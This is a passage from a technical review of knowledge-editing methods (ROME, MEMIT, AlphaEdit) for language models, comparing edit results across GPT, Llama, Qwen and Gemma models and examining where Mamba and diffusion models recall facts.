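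These failures may come partly from old code. Fang and colleagues report an overall score of 54.5 for ROME on GPT-J after 2,000 edits. That is close to the score *Rebuilding ROME* reports for the original code, which mixes averaged and bare keys, and far below its score for using averaged keys throughout. Comparing corrected ROME on gated and GPT models over thousands of edits would be more informative than any of the ROME rows here.

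AlphaEdit is a modification of MEMIT designed for long sequences. It starts from the same second moment of ordinary keys that ROME uses, K₀K₀ᵀ, and finds the directions in which these keys hardly vary. In practice, Fang and colleagues keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at most 0.01 and build from them a matrix P that projects any key onto the quiet directions. The change to W is

ΔW = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

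where R = M₁ − WK₁ is the gap to close and the columns of K_p are the keys of all earlier edits. For a single first edit this reduces to

ΔW = (v* − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀPk)

This is ROME's rank-one update with P in place of C⁻¹, plus a 1 in the denominator that keeps the change small. C⁻¹ makes the edit avoid directions that ordinary text uses, while P removes them from the edit completely. If another key k′ lies entirely in those directions, Pk′ is zero and the output for k′ does not change. The method needs subject keys with a substantial part outside those directions, because otherwise kᵀPk is small and the edit moves the output only slightly toward its target.

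The next table shows the results after 2,000 edits. Each cell gives efficacy, generalization and specificity as percentages. RECT, another variant, limits how much an edit changes the weights.

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, unedited | 22.2 / 24.3 / 78.5 | 16.2 / 18.6 / 83.1 | 7.9 / 10.6 / 89.5 |
| CounterFact, ROME | 54.6 / 51.2 / 52.7 | 57.5 / 54.2 / 52.1 | 64.4 / 61.4 / 49.4 |
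| CounterFact, MEMIT | 94.7 / 85.8 / 60.5 | 98.6 / 95.5 / 63.6 | 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 |
| CounterFact, RECT | 92.2 / 81.2 / 65.1 | 98.8 / 86.6 / 72.2 | 66.1 / 63.6 / 61.4 |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 99.5 / 94.0 / 66.4 | 99.8 / 96.4 / 75.5 | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 |
| zsRE, unedited | 22.2 / 31.3 / 24.2 | 26.3 / 25.8 / 27.4 | 37.0 / 36.3 / 31.9 |
| zsRE, ROME | 47.5 / 43.6 / 14.3 | 56.4 / 54.7 / 9.9 | 2.0 / 1.8 / 0.7 |
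| zsRE, MEMIT | 79.2 / 71.4 / 26.4 | 94.9 / 90.2 / 30.4 | 34.6 / 31.3 / 18.5 |
| zsRE, RECT | 81.0 / 73.1 / 24.9 | 96.4 / 91.2 / 27.8 | 86.1 / 80.5 / 31.7 |
| zsRE, AlphaEdit | 94.8 / 86.1 / 25.9 | 99.8 / 96.0 / 28.3 | 94.5 / 91.1 / 32.6 |

MEMIT's efficacy on CounterFact was 33 points lower in Llama-3-8B than in GPT-J. On zsRE it was 60 points lower, and Llama-3-8B gave the desired answer to slightly fewer of the edited questions than before editing. With AlphaEdit, these gaps between the models shrank to 0.9 and 5.3 points.

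Fang and colleagues describe AlphaEdit as one extra line of code in MEMIT. It changes how the update is computed but finds keys and target values the same way. If the keys and values had been wrong for a gated model, better protection of old knowledge could not have brought efficacy to 98.9%. MEMIT's collapse in Llama-3 is therefore weak evidence that the model's facts can't be edited, and much stronger evidence that damage accumulates from one batch to the next.

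AlphaEdit does not remove that damage entirely. CounterFact specificity fell by 21.6 points in Llama-3, compared with 7.6 in GPT-J and 12.1 in GPT-2 XL. The mathematical guarantee covers only keys that have no component in the quiet directions, and the keys of neighbouring subjects may not meet this condition. The effect of the 0.01 cut-off also depends on the size of a model's keys. If one model's keys are ten times as large as another's, its eigenvalues are 100 times as large, and fewer directions count as quiet.

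### Newer dense models

Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's efficacy, generalization and specificity scores to within about two points in all three original models. They then applied it to Llama-3.2, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 models under the same conditions, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They did not run ROME or MEMIT, so the following results for newer models are evidence about a method related to ROME, not about ROME itself.

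| CounterFact, per cent | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 94.6 | 78.1 → 66.1 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 96.1 | 83.4 → 75.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 93.4 | 89.5 → 69.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 90.9 | 87.1 → 66.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.7 | 87.0 | 85.1 → 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8 | 88.8 | 84.0 → 80.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.3 | 48.2 | 86.1 → 55.2 |
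| Phi-3-3.8B | 48.9 | 50.0 | 54.5 → 49.7 |

Qwen2.5-3B did as well as GPT-J on the edited prompts and kept more of the neighbouring facts, but did worse on paraphrases. Its efficacy on zsRE was 96.8%, and both Llama-3.2 models reached at least 88%.

One of the two causes of the failure in Gemma-2 was an error in the evaluation code. Gemma-2's tokenizer puts a start token in front of every string, including the answers to be scored, so the code looked up the start token instead of the answer. All scores were near zero until Suresh and Hariharan fixed this. After the fix, the unedited model gave "Paris" a probability of 20% as the capital of France, as expected, but edits still failed.

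They trace the remaining failure to a normalisation step that Gemma-2 applies to the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. This step violates the first of ROME's five assumptions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that W_down returns (1, 1) and the edit should add (2, 0) to the residual stream. The method changes the output to (3, 1). RMSNorm, ignoring its learned scale, divides this by its root mean square of 2.24, giving (1.34, 0.45). The edit therefore changes the residual stream by (0.34, −0.55) instead of (2, 0).

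This problem affects methods that set their target in the residual stream, such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit. ROME instead overwrites the MLP's output during its search. If it does so before the normalisation, the search accounts for the normalisation, and the edited matrix reproduces the same v*. Gemma 3 also normalises the MLP output, and ROME worked well on it in Datta and colleagues' experiments. Better code could therefore probably remove the obstacle in Gemma-2.

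Phi-3's results are stranger. Even before editing, it gave Paris a slightly lower probability (0.014%) than Berlin (0.017%) as the capital of France, although its generated text was fluent and factually coherent. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Phi-3's stacked weight matrices are the cause, but stacking W_gate and W_up does not affect an edit to W_down. Tokenization is a more likely cause. The test string for Paris became two tokens, the first of which is a bare space in the vocabulary Phi-3 shares with Llama-2. An unexpected extra space could make any city improbable. If the search for new values used the same tokens, the edits would also have had the wrong target.

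Longer sequences gave erratic results. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was 48% to 49% in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. After 10,000, it was still about 48% in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-3B, but 69.4% in Llama-3-8B and 97.8% in GPT-J. More edits should not restore thousands of lost facts. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact. A fault in the runs with 5,000 edits seems at least as likely as a real failure in all four models at that point.

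Their tests of general abilities show a clearer difference. After 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's F1 score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. GPT-J's score on BoolQ fell much less. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama-3 started well above the GPT models and ended near their level.

### Does the gated MLP explain the differences?

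Llama and Qwen respond differently to editing, which is evidence against the idea that gating makes models harder to edit. Under AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-3B lost 4 points of specificity and Llama-3.2-3B lost 21, although both have SwiGLU MLPs and are about the same size. The two GPT models also differ, by 11 points in the overall score for one MEMIT batch and 5 for AlphaEdit. Gating cannot explain these gaps, which are as large as many of those between GPT-J and Llama.

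What a model knew before editing explains part of the gap in specificity. Llama-3-8B got 89.5% of the neighbour prompts right before editing, so it had more to lose than GPT-2 XL with 78.1%. A badly damaged model ends up near 50% on this measure, and we can therefore ask how much of its lead over 50% each model lost in the experiments of Suresh and Hariharan:

| Model | Share of the lead lost |
|---|---|
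| Qwen2.5-3B | 12% |
| GPT-J | 23% |
| GPT-2 XL | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72% |

The Llama models still do worst, so prior knowledge doesn't fully explain the differences. Within the Llama family, smaller models lose more. Qwen's good result may also reflect weaker edits, since the edits generalized less well to paraphrases than those on GPT-J or Llama-3-8B. Settings that make an edit stronger usually improve results on paraphrases and worsen them on neighbours. Matching models on one measure before comparing them on the other would separate this effect from a real difference between models.

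Settings are probably the most important factor in the batch results. Gupta and colleagues took their settings from earlier work, and Baghel and colleagues used the defaults in EasyEdit. MEMIT was developed on GPT-J, so the layers it edits and the weight it gives to old knowledge may not suit another model. PMET's success in Llama-2 and AlphaEdit's in Llama-3 show that computing the update differently can remove most of a large deficit.

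The choice of layer could explain some of the rest. Gupta and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B at layer 5, while Yoon and colleagues got the best results at layer 1 in their sweep. But ROME's score on Llama-2-7B at layer 5 was within a point of its score on GPT-J, so a poorly chosen layer does little harm to single edits. The choice might matter more in batches, where a layer has to hold many facts at once. None of these studies varied the layer and the batch size together on both gated and GPT models.

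Isolating the effect of gating would require two models trained on the same text that differ only in their MLPs. The available models also differ in training data, tokenizer and depth, among other things. On present evidence, gating is a poor explanation for low edit scores, but something particular to Llama models makes their neighbouring facts easier to damage with long sequences of edits.

### How the measure changes the result

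Besides CounterFact's usual comparison of two answers, Baghel and colleagues counted how often the desired answer was the most probable of all. The table gives their overall scores on both measures:

| CounterFact, 1,000 edits | More probable of two | Most probable of all |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 83.0 | 42.7 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 83.7 | 50.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT, second round | 74.7 | 9.0 |
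| Llama-2-7B, PMET | 90.3 | 77.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME in sequence | 55 | 0 |

The stricter measure widens MEMIT's gap between Llama-2 and GPT-J from 11 to 27 points but narrows PMET's from 3.3 points to 0.3.

Comparing the probabilities of two answers is least reliable as a test when the model has collapsed. In repeated rounds of ROME on GPT-2 XL, the success rate on zsRE was 100% after the fourth round and 0% after the fifth, but the desired answer was never the most probable one after either round. Fang and colleagues' result for ROME in Llama-3-8B has the same flaw. ROME's efficacy of 64.4% on CounterFact looks like partial success and is higher than in either GPT model, but its efficacy on zsRE is 2.0%.

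Even the stricter measure can be lenient when an answer has several tokens. Evaluation code often feeds the correct beginning of the answer into the model and checks only whether the next token is right, a practice called teacher forcing. If the answer is "Los Angeles", the model is given "Los" before it predicts "Angeles". In free generation, which is what users rely on, the model has to produce the first token itself, continue from its own output and stop at the right point.

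CounterFact measures the fluency and consistency of generated text. Fluency is the entropy of the text's two- and three-word sequences, which falls when the text becomes repetitive. Consistency is how closely the text resembles reference text that fits the new fact. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, Fang and colleagues report a consistency of 3.3 for ROME, 6.6 for MEMIT and 32.4 for AlphaEdit, compared with 24.1 before editing. In GPT-J, MEMIT reached 34.9. By this measure too, MEMIT failed in Llama-3 but worked in GPT-J, and AlphaEdit worked in both.

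Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce AlphaEdit's results on generated text. Their consistency scores were 3.4 for Llama-3-8B, 2.6 for GPT-2 XL and 15.4 for GPT-J, while Fang and colleagues reported 32.4, 39.4 and 42.1. However, the unedited models scored just as low, which points to a fault in the text-generation code. That code processed prompts of different lengths in one batch and may have misaligned them.

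When they generated text for one prompt at a time with a standard function, consistency in the unedited models came close to the published values. In the edited models, consistency stayed low and the text remained incoherent, even though efficacy, generalization and specificity matched the original paper. They give no scores for this corrected test and could not determine whether the editing or another fault in the code caused the problem. It appeared in GPT models as well as in Llama, so it is not evidence of a weakness specific to gated models. It leaves open whether a model with an efficacy of 99% can write a sensible sentence about the new fact.

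## Where Mamba recalls facts

ROME assumes that a model recalls facts in its middle-layer MLPs. Mamba, a language model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, has no MLPs or attention, so it must recall facts elsewhere. Whether ROME has anything to edit in Mamba depends on whether the model still gathers information about a subject in one place.

### The Mamba block

Mamba does the work of attention and of the MLP in one kind of block, and its version with 2.8 billion parameters stacks 64 of them. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, describe what the block at layer l does to one token (normalisation left out):

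a = W_a h(l−1)

c = SiLU(Conv(a))

s = SSM(c)

g = SiLU(W_g h(l−1))

o = W_o (s ⊙ g), h(l) = h(l−1) + o

W_a and W_g each map the residual stream to a vector twice as wide, and W_o maps the product of the two paths back.

The path through a, c and s is the only one that brings in earlier tokens. The convolution mixes each entry of a with the same entry at the three tokens before it. The state-space model (SSM) then keeps a small memory z for each entry of c and updates it at every token t:

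z_t = A_t z_{t−1} + B_t c_t, s_t = R_t z_t

A_t determines how much of the old memory is kept, B_t how strongly the new token enters it, and R_t what the block reads out. Gu and Dao call the model selective because all three depend on the current token, so it can keep a name in memory and ignore filler words. The memory has a fixed size, so processing long texts takes little compute, but the model cannot access an earlier token directly as attention can.

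The gate g depends only on the current token's residual stream, so the block has the same form as a gated MLP, with s in place of the up branch. Like W_down, W_o is linear and its output goes straight into the residual stream. Unlike the up branch, s contains information from earlier tokens, so W_o outputs both what a transformer would get from attention and what it would get from an MLP.

### Tracing 400 facts

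Sen Sharma and colleagues traced Mamba-2.8b and, for comparison, Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size trained on the same text collection, the Pile. They used 400 facts from RELATIONS, a dataset of 47 relations, 26 of them factual. The facts covered six of the factual relations, such as the capital of a country or the headquarters of a company.

They swapped the subject for another instead of adding noise to it. For example, the clean prompt might be "Michael Jordan professionally played", with the answer "basketball", and the corrupted prompt replaces Jordan with Pelé, so that the model answers "soccer". Swapping avoids the unnatural internal states that noise can produce. It also makes the test narrower, because Pelé is an athlete too and a restored state only has to supply what distinguishes Jordan from him. They also divided the recovered probability by the amount lost, so an indirect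 effect of 1 means full recovery. Their values are therefore not comparable with the percentage points that Meng and colleagues reported for GPT-2 XL.

Restoring the residual stream had strong effects at an early and a late site, just as in GPT. To find out which part of the block was responsible, they restored s, g or o over windows of ten layers:

| Restored state | Early site | Late site |
|---|---|---|
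| Mamba, state-space output s | weak | strong |
| Mamba, gate g | very weak, but stronger than at the late site | hardly any |
| Mamba, block output o | strong | strong |
| Pythia, attention output | weak | strong |
| Pythia, MLP output | strong | weak |

Mamba's state-space output behaves like attention. No component of Mamba behaves like Pythia's MLPs, which have a strong effect at the early site and almost none at the late one. The gate shows the same pattern, but its effect is much too small to match theirs.

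A ten-layer window covers about a sixth of Mamba's depth but almost a third of Pythia's 32 layers. Wider windows tend to give larger and more blurred effects, so comparing where effects appear in the two models is safer than comparing their size.

### Blocking one path at a time

Restoring a state shows that it is enough to bring an answer back, not which later computations it needs. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore adapted the experiment in which Meng and colleagues froze GPT-2's MLPs:

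1. They run the model on the corrupted prompt and save s at one token, in every layer.
2. They run the corrupted prompt again and restore the clean residual stream at that token in one layer.
3. In the same run, they hold s at that token to its saved, corrupted values. The restored state can then no longer act through s there.
4. They compare the indirect effect with that of an ordinary restoration. The drop measures how much of the effect needed the blocked path.

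They did the same for g and for o, at the last subject token and at the last token of the prompt.

Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token had a strong effect up to layer 46 and almost none after it. At the last token of the prompt, the effect jumped to 1 just after layer 46. The information about the answer evidently moves from the subject to the end of the prompt at this depth. Pythia shows the same shift less sharply. Blocking s or o at the end of the prompt also reduced the effect considerably in layers 47 to 50, so information is still reaching the last token in those layers.

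At the last subject token, blocking any of the three paths reduced the effect of restoring states before about layer 27. Blocking o reduced it most, followed by g and then s. States restored at later layers depended less on further processing at the subject, presumably because they already contained the facts used at later tokens.

The experiment can't show that W_o plays a larger role in recall than the other two paths, although Sen Sharma and colleagues take the ranking as a sign that it does. W_o is a fixed matrix, so s and g fully determine the output o. Blocking both s and g would therefore have exactly the same effect as blocking o, leaving no effect to attribute to W_o alone.

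They also tried to isolate W_o by subtracting the effects of restoring s and g from the effect of restoring o, and found a clear remainder at the early site. But multiplying s and g is enough to produce a remainder. Suppose that in one channel, s and g are both 1 in the corrupted run and both 2 in the clean run. Restoring either one raises their product from 1 to 2, a gain of 1, while restoring both raises it to 4, a gain of 3. Subtracting the two separate gains from 3 leaves a remainder of 1, which comes from the two paths acting together and would be there even if W_o were the identity matrix.

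The experiments still suggest that the model needs both s and g at the early site, and that neither is enough alone. The state that matters there is their product, the vector that enters W_o. This is useful for ROME because the key in a gated MLP is also a product of two branches, and the rank-one edits that Sen Sharma and colleagues made to Mamba worked best in W_o.

### Reading a fact out of the subject's state

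Tracing shows where information is but not how the model extracts it. In transformers, the step from a subject's middle-layer state to the answer is roughly linear for some relations. If x is that state and F(x) the model's final output for one relation, the approximation is

F(x) ≈ βJx + b

where J is the matrix of derivatives of F, averaged over five example subjects and cut to a low rank, b is a constant vector and β a scaling factor. Its faithfulness is the share of facts for which this formula still gives the right answer.

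Faithfulness exceeded 50% for 10 of the 26 factual relations in Mamba-2.8b and for 11 in Pythia-2.8b. It was poor in both models for relations with many possible answers. The scaling factor, rank and layer all came from a search for good settings, so the counts are closer to the achievable results than to typical ones. Nothing in these counts suggests that Mamba's states are harder to read than a transformer's.

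### Following information between tokens

With attention, an experimenter can cut the connection between two tokens. Each token q gives every earlier token k a weight, and setting that weight to zero stops q from reading k directly. Mamba has no such weights, but one can unroll its recurrence into a similar sum:

s_q = Σ_{k≤q} R_q (A_q ⋯ A_{k+1}) B_k c_k

Each term is what token q retains from token k, but subtracting it does not remove all of token k's influence on q, because the convolution also mixes a_k into the convolved vectors of the next three tokens. The SiLU after the convolution is nonlinear, so a_k's share of those vectors cannot be subtracted exactly. When Sen Sharma and colleagues removed only the term for token k, Mamba could often still use that token.

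They settled for a cruder intervention, which replaces a_k with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and so hides token k from all later tokens at once. On 700 facts, again with windows of ten layers, they found the following:

- Hiding the tokens outside the subject, which specify the relation, lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50% in early-to-middle layers.
- Hiding the whole subject did most damage in two places. One was the earliest layers, where Mamba has to join the pieces of a name. The other was layers 43 to 48, which matches the handover near layer 46.
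- Hiding only the last subject token did most damage around layers 20 and 21. They suggest that Mamba needs to have recognised the full name by then in order to recall facts about it.

Replacing a_k also changes s at token k itself, so the damage around layer 20 may come from disturbing the subject's own processing rather than from cutting off later tokens. The method also cannot show what the last token of the prompt reads directly, since it disturbs every token in between.

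A year later, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, went back to cutting single connections. They set the term connecting two tokens to zero in nine neighbouring layers at a time and accepted that information could still leak through the convolution. This leak can matter in short prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the convolution at "by" still reaches back to "Music" if every word is one token. They therefore probably underestimated the effects for subjects in such cases, but the effects they measured were large enough to show a clear pattern.

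The study used 672 CounterFact facts that all its models completed correctly. In Mamba, Falcon-Mamba (a larger model of the same design), Mamba-2 and GPT-2, blocking the flow of information from the subject to the last token hurt recall most in layers somewhat past the middle. Llama 3 and Mistral showed the same pattern. The subject's information thus reaches the end of the prompt at a similar relative depth in all of these models.

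Other connections differed. GPT-2 relied on direct information flow from the relation's words to the last token in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models relied on it only in later layers. This doesn't contradict the early effect that Sen Sharma and colleagues found, because they hid the relation from all later tokens, not just the last one. Unlike the Mamba models, the transformers also depended on the first token of the text.

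When Endy and colleagues removed the last token's own term in the final nine layers of Mamba, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. They don't explain this odd result. The right answer already ranked first for every fact in the set, so anything that makes the model more confident in its top choice would have this effect, even without improving recall.

They also sorted the channels by how fast their memory fades. Blocking the slowest third did almost as much damage as blocking all channels, and blocking the fastest third did almost none. A channel whose memory fades within a few tokens could hardly carry information about the subject to the end of a sentence, so this result mainly confirms that the method measures what it should.

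### Does left-to-right prediction cause the early site?

Mamba and transformers differ so much in architecture that Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect the cause lies elsewhere. They speculate that "the autoregressive language modeling task itself induces a pattern of localized factual recall". Autoregressive models process text from left to right, so they can first identify a subject at the end of its name. That is also a useful point at which to recall facts about the subject, since the text that follows may require any of them. The researchers expect future left-to-right models to show the same pattern.

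Mamba-2 is a weak test of this prediction. *StateX* (2025) gives its formulas: each head multiplies a memory matrix by a single decay factor, then adds the product of two vectors computed from the current token. This is simpler than Mamba's recurrence and closer to attention. Endy and colleagues found that information flows from the subject to the last token in Mamba-2, as the conjecture predicts. But their method measures what passes between tokens, not where the model recalls a fact, and they say it does not explain why the architectures converge. No one has yet traced the recall of facts at the last subject token in Mamba-2.

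Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream allow a stronger test of whether the early site depends on left-to-right order, because every token can see those on both sides. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that LLaDA, trained from scratch in this way, has an early MLP site at the last subject token, as Llama-3-8B does. This suggests that the site does not require left-to-right order. Dream has one too, but its training started from the weights of Qwen2.5, so it may have inherited the site.

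Left-to-right order is therefore not necessary, though it may help. The early site was weaker and more spread out in both diffusion models than in their left-to-right counterparts, even on facts that both models in a pair gave similar probabilities. LLaDA and Llama-3-8B have the same size and depth but different training data, so the data could also explain the difference between them.

The order seems to matter more for what the model recalls at this site. In a left-to-right model, the state at "Space Needle" can't depend on a question that comes after it. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced LLaDA by replacing the subject with mask tokens and found that the first attention layer copies the wording of the relation into the subject's position. Restoring that layer's attention recovered 24% of the lost probability, and 84% of this effect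 remained when they let the subject tokens attend only to the relation in that layer. Restoring MLPs 1 to 8 alone recovered 78% of the lost probability, and restoring them together with the first attention layer recovered 94%.

LLaDA thus looks up a fact with a key that already combines the subject with the question. When Guo and colleagues showed the object and hid the subject, the same process happened at the object. These results would better fit a revised conjecture in which left-to-right reading forces a model to recall facts about a subject before it reaches the question, but the tendency to recall them at the subject's position has some other cause. The conjecture is about the position and depth of recall, not the module, so it is compatible with the evidence for early attention in Qwen.

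Hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers like Mamba's with some layers of ordinary attention, would be a natural next test. Research on them has mostly studied something else, the retrieval of items from the prompt:

- Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off attention in RecurrentGemma and Jamba, and retrieval fell to 0%.
- Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, let Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 keep only one kind of memory of a text. With attention's memory, the models retained 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items. With only the recurrent memory they looked up nothing, but still followed an instruction about which language to answer in.
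- Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that recurrent layers in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 prepare the query with which an attention layer then looks up the item. When they copied the output of the right recurrent layers from one prompt into another, Qwen3.5-9B answered the first prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases.

If stored facts travel in the same way, attention in a hybrid would do what s does at the late site in Mamba. We could infer little from this about the early site, where the model has to recall a fact that is not in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues have one result on stored knowledge, from cutting off the upper layers of Qwen3.5-9B. The ability to look up items appeared suddenly at layer 19, while scores on six tests of knowledge and common sense rose gradually with depth. A gradual rise does not rule out a localised early site, since these tests require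 much more than recalling single facts, and a shortened model may be unable to express what it has recalled.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, come closer to studying how models recall facts. They gave models examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and looked for the heads whose output indicates which task the model is doing. In the hybrids Hymba and Zamba2 these heads were mainly in attention, and in Mamba the middle layers were important. Adding the heads' average output to a prompt without examples helped most models but barely affected Mamba-2, which Wang and colleagues suspect uses another mechanism. Even two versions of Mamba may therefore differ in how they represent the question. All of these measurements were at the last token of the prompt, so they don't show where the models recall the capital itself. Finding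 that out would require running Sen Sharma and colleagues' tracing experiment on a hybrid model or on RWKV, another recurrent language model without attention, and apparently nobody has published such an experiment.

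## Rank-one edits to Mamba's three projection matrices

Tracing did not identify any part of the Mamba block as the counterpart of a transformer's MLP, so Sen Sharma and colleagues tried ROME on all three of the block's large matrices in every layer of Mamba-2.8b. Two of these matrices, W_a and W_g, read from the residual stream, and the third, W_o, writes to it.

### Keys and values

Let x be the normalised residual stream that enters the block at the last subject token. W_a and W_g both multiply x, so x is the key for both. The key for W_o is the product s ⊙ g of the state-space output and the gate. The residual stream of Mamba-2.8b has 2,560 entries, and the vectors inside the block have twice as many.

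| Edited matrix | Key | Entries in the key | Entries in the value | Steps between the edited output and the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_a | x | 2,560 | 5,120 | convolution, SiLU, recurrence, multiplication by g, W_o |
| W_g | x | 2,560 | 5,120 | SiLU, multiplication by s, W_o |
| W_o | s ⊙ g | 5,120 | 2,560 | none |

ROME's formula applies unchanged to each matrix, using that matrix's own key. W_a and W_g in one layer share the same key covariance C, which takes up 26 MB in 32-bit numbers. W_o has a separate C, which takes up 105 MB. In Pythia-2.8b, the transformer used for comparison, the down-projection has a key of 10,240 entries and a C of 419 MB.

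In a gated MLP, a desired MLP output can correspond to many possible outputs of the gate or up matrix, or to none. ROME avoids working backwards from the MLP output if it searches for v* directly at the output of the edited matrix. Gradient descent adjusts that output until the model predicts the new object, regardless of the operations in between. Many vectors can produce this prediction, and the starting point and step size determine which one the search finds.

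Editing all three matrices requires some changes to the code. In *compute v*, a published copy of ROME's value search, the trial vector is as long as the residual stream. That fits W_o but is only half the length needed for W_a or W_g. Mamba's standard implementation also stores W_a and W_g as one stacked matrix, so an edit to one must leave the other's rows unchanged.

An edit to W_a affects later tokens within the same layer, whereas edits to W_g or W_o at the subject affect other tokens only in higher layers. The new output of W_a enters the convolution at the next three tokens and the memory that all later tokens read. Mamba also computes A_t, B_t and R_t from the convolved vector c, so the edit changes how quickly the memory fades and what the block reads from it.

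### How earlier text enters the key of W_o

The key s ⊙ g is a product like the key of a gated MLP, but s also contains information from earlier tokens. Writing s(q←j) for the part of s that token q retains from token j, the key at the last subject token q is

k = Σ_{j≤q} g_q ⊙ s(q←j)

In a gated MLP, earlier text can affect the key only through the MLP's input x. In Mamba, earlier text affects x through the layers below and also enters through the recurrence inside the block.

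This makes subjects easier to distinguish at W_o in early layers. In the first layer, x is only the normalised embedding of one token. If "Jordan" is a single token, W_a and W_g have the same key for it in "Michael Jordan" and "the Kingdom of Jordan", so an edit to either matrix would affect both. W_o's key already differs between the two phrases, because the convolution and the memory have brought in "Michael". CounterFact's specificity score would rarely detect this kind of unintended change, because it tests other athletes, whose names mostly end in other tokens.

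The recurrence could also make the key of W_o less stable. For example, with two channels and C equal to the identity, if the stored key is (2, 1) and the opening of a later prompt adds (−1, 1), the new key is (1, 2). Its dot product with the stored key is 4, compared with 5 for the stored key with itself, so the edit produces 80% of the intended change in the output. Averaging the key over random prefixes should reduce such losses. Sen Sharma and colleagues do not report key similarities, so it is unclear whether keys vary more in Mamba than in a transformer.

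A partial match still moves the output of W_o in the right direction, but this is not guaranteed for W_g. An edit that changes the gate by Δg changes the block's output by W_o(s ⊙ Δg), whose direction depends on s. For example, let Δg be (1, 1) and W_o the identity. With s = (2, 0) the output changes by (2, 0), and with s = (0, 2) it changes by (0, 2), which is perpendicular. The search for v* can account for this only by finding a gate that works across all the prefixes it uses.

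When a one-token subject starts a prompt, no tokens come before it, so the sum above has only one term. ROME's averaged key has many more because it is computed with prefixes. In GPT-2 XL, the bare key, computed without prefixes, differs so much from the averaged key for such subjects that single edits ruined the model when the code mixed the two. Endy and colleagues found that Mamba doesn't rely on the first token as GPT-2 does, so its first-token keys may be less unusual. But nobody seems to have checked, and a few ruinous edits would barely change an average over 2,000 facts.

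### The sweep over layers

Sen Sharma and colleagues used the first 2,000 CounterFact records. They edited each record separately at each of Mamba's three projection matrices in all 64 layers, for 384,000 edits, and at the down-projection in each of Pythia's 32 layers, for another 64,000. They plot the scores as curves without stating values, so their results show which matrix did better and at which layers, but not by how much.

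Editing any of the three matrices gave high overall scores over a range of early-to-middle layers. W_o did best, mainly because its edits generalized better to paraphrases. Its specificity was only competitive with that of the other two.

Rank-one edits to W_g performed well in many layers, but performance dropped suddenly at some layers in the middle of the model. Sen Sharma and colleagues describe the results on their project page as unpredictable after layer 30.

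Edits to W_a in early layers generalized poorly, while early edits to W_g and W_o generalized well. The project page lists specificity, not generalization, as the weakness of early W_a edits, but this is probably a mistake, since the paper explicitly contrasts the matrices on generalization. The paper links the difference to the blocking experiment, in which the path through s mattered less at the last subject token than the gate or the block's output.

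Since W_a and W_g have the same key and the same C, a difference between them in the same layer must come from the value or from how the model processes it afterwards. One possible cause is the wording of the edited prompt. The search for v* varies the text before the subject but keeps the words after it, and the convolution immediately carries a new output of W_a to those words. In early layers, the states at those words still closely reflect the words themselves, so the search could find a value that works only with that wording and fails on paraphrases. Varying the words after the subject during the search would test this.

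Generalization and the overall score fell for edits to both W_g and W_o after about layer 43. This agrees with the tracing results, in which information about the subject moves to later tokens in layers 43 to 48. An edit to the subject's state above these layers comes too late to change most of the subject information that reaches the end of the prompt. The search may still find a value strong enough to change the output for the prompt it optimises, but there is little reason to expect that value to work on other wordings.

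Sen Sharma and colleagues compare Mamba with Pythia and conclude only generally that edits to W_o have good generalization and specificity at a range of layers, much as edits to the down-projection do in Pythia and GPT. Without stated values, this doesn't establish that Mamba is as easy to edit as a transformer.

CounterFact's lenient measure of success may also make the result look better than it is. The Mamba experiments do not report how much more probable the new object is than the old one on average, and they do not include zsRE, a stricter test.

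Each edit also started from an unedited model, and transformers that did well on single edits still collapsed after a thousand edits in a row. The experiments covered only Mamba-2.8b, the largest Mamba model available at the time.

### Inserting false months with MEMIT

The only other published edits of Mamba seem to be in an appendix to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), which studies how an edit distorts a model's representation of related concepts. When a model processes the months of the year, its hidden states form a ring in calendar order. The study used MEMIT to insert false statements about which month comes a given number of months after another, with the false answers at varying distances of one to three months from the true ones.

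Larger errors distorted the ring more, both in Llama-3-8B and in Mamba-2.8b. The experimenters adapted MEMIT to Mamba following Sen Sharma and colleagues, so they presumably edited W_o. They measured the distortion at layer 38 of 64 in Mamba and layer 19 of 32 in Llama, both 59% of the way through the model. These were the earliest layers where the ring was visible.

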